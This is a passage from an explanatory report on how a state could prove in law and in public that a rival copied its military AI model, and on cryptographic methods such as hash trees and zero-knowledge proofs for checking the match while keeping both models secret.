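Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a case that is 52 percent likely to be true falls well short of that. They must also show that the conduct fits a particular crime, and Just Security notes that it is unsettled whether a model's answers qualify as trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised access may fit distillation through fake accounts better. Stolen weights are easier to describe as a trade secret, but the prosecution would still have to prove who took them. Economic espionage would be harder still to prove, as the case against Linwei Ding showed.

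International courts have no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four that lawyers use. The lowest is prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it. The others, in ascending order, are preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers often understand a preponderance to mean more likely than not. The example would barely meet that standard, and would fail it if the prior were slightly lower.

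The ICJ has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges, such as Bosnia's accusation of genocide against Serbia. Copying a drone's software is much less serious, so the court might accept weaker evidence, but showing that the claim is more likely than not to be true may not be enough. The court can also hear the dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

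According to CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, a state that takes countermeasures without going to court acts unlawfully if it targets the wrong country, even if its mistake was reasonable. A state that acts when it is 52 percent sure of its attribution has a 48 percent chance of doing so. Many lawyers therefore favour a sliding scale, with stronger evidence required for more severe responses.

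### Accusing a state in public

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The 2021 UN report also encourages a victim to consult the state it suspects. In a copying dispute, consultation could help if the accused state offered dated checkpoints or named a public model that the accuser had overlooked.

A state can substantiate an accusation without publishing the evidence. The UK government maintains that states have no general legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution. CCDCOE lists ten other states that reject a duty to publish, including the United States, France, Germany and Israel. Germany still thinks states should provide information and reasoning, because this can make an accusation more credible. Russia has argued that states should not publicly blame another country without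 supplying the necessary technical evidence.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a match shows the enemy that the accuser can read its weapons' software. But if governments publish nothing, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful accusation from a mistaken or invented one. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and Coco's team warn that undisclosed evidence increases the risk of false attributions and unjustified retaliation.

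Eichensehr (2020) proposes a new legal requirement that public attributions include enough evidence for others to cross-check them. For a copied model, the accuser could meet much of this requirement by publishing the comparison program, the control results, the estimated error rates and the name of the public ancestor. Outsiders would still have to trust the accuser about what the two secret models contained.

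### Letting others check the match

If the enemy's suspect model really is a copy, publishing it would give every other country most of the accuser's own model. The accuser therefore needs a way to let others check the comparison while keeping both models secret.

The simplest way is to use an examiner whom both the accuser and its audience trust. The examiner brings an agreed test program to a computer with no network connection, loads both models, checks their hashes and runs the test. Only the scores and a short report leave the room. The examiner can also repeat the test on the accuser's controls and inspect the custody records for the wreck. The necessary technology exists, but an examiner whom rival states would trust may be harder to find. There seems to be no public example of an examiner settling a dispute over a military model this way.

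An examiner can use a hash registered before the dispute to confirm that the accuser has not altered its model since. But *Training Leaves Traces* points out that hashes cannot match a model to a modified copy.

Registering a hash tree would let the accuser later prove that a few blocks of weights belonged to the registered model without revealing the rest. The accuser would divide its weights into small blocks, add a secret random number to each and hash the blocks separately. It would then hash the hashes together in pairs until only one remained, and publish that one. To prove that particular blocks belonged to the model, it would reveal them and the hashes connecting them to the published one.

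For a detector with seven million weights, a public lottery could select blocks containing 10,000 of them, or about 0.14 percent. If the accuser revealed those weights and the corresponding ones from the suspect model, anyone could compare how each set had changed from the public ancestor. With a sample this large, the cosine between the two sets of changes would typically have a sampling error of only about 0.01, so outsiders could distinguish 0.7 from 0.2. Hash trees are standard cryptography, but nobody appears to have tested this use of them on a disputed model.

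With a zero-knowledge proof, the accuser would not have to reveal any weights. The accuser first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, as a hash does. It then produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy a stated condition. Anyone can check the proof, but they learn only that the condition holds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out such proofs for language models, including proofs of statements that compare two versions of a model.

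In the drone case, the condition could be that the two models' changes from their public ancestor have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The accuser would have to commit to its own model before obtaining the suspect's, and someone who witnessed the wreck being opened would have to sign the commitment to the suspect model.

Researchers have built several parts of such a system.

| What a proof shows | Work so far |
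|---|---|
| A suspect model contains the owner's watermark | ZKROWNN is a complete system for this |
| A secret model gave a particular output | ZKTorch does this for a range of models |
| Committed weights came from committed training data | ZkAudit also lets auditors ask further questions about them |
| Committed changes lead from a base model to a derived one | *ZKPROV* includes such a proof for each layer |
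| Two secret military detectors share private changes | No public demonstration found |

ZKROWNN is the method best suited to an ownership dispute. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes how ZKROWNN proves that a model contains a watermark without revealing the secret trigger, using only a few kilobytes of data and a small proof. This would remove one objection to using watermark triggers in weapons, although an enemy might still discover the trigger by other means.

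*ZKPROV* (2025) is closer to the comparison an accuser needs because it works with the differences between a base model and its descendant. However, it is designed to let a cooperative provider prove which data it used, not to show that an enemy's model is a copy. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) outlines a related protocol in which the owner hashes a fingerprint and proves that the hash came from its private weights.

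The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs about AI models has been the amount of computation they require. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports that general methods have been too inefficient for today's large models, while faster specialised ones work for only a few kinds of model. Its system is up to six times as fast as an earlier general one. Proofs about training are less advanced, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work as beginning to produce prototypes.

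Comparing two small detectors should take much less computation. Calculating the cosine similarity between two sets of seven million weights takes about 21 million multiplications, while running a detector of that size on a single image takes several billion. The proof would also have to show that the weights match their commitments, which adds computation, but the whole task looks feasible with existing methods. A government that wanted this option could test it now on two versions of its own detector, without waiting for a real case.
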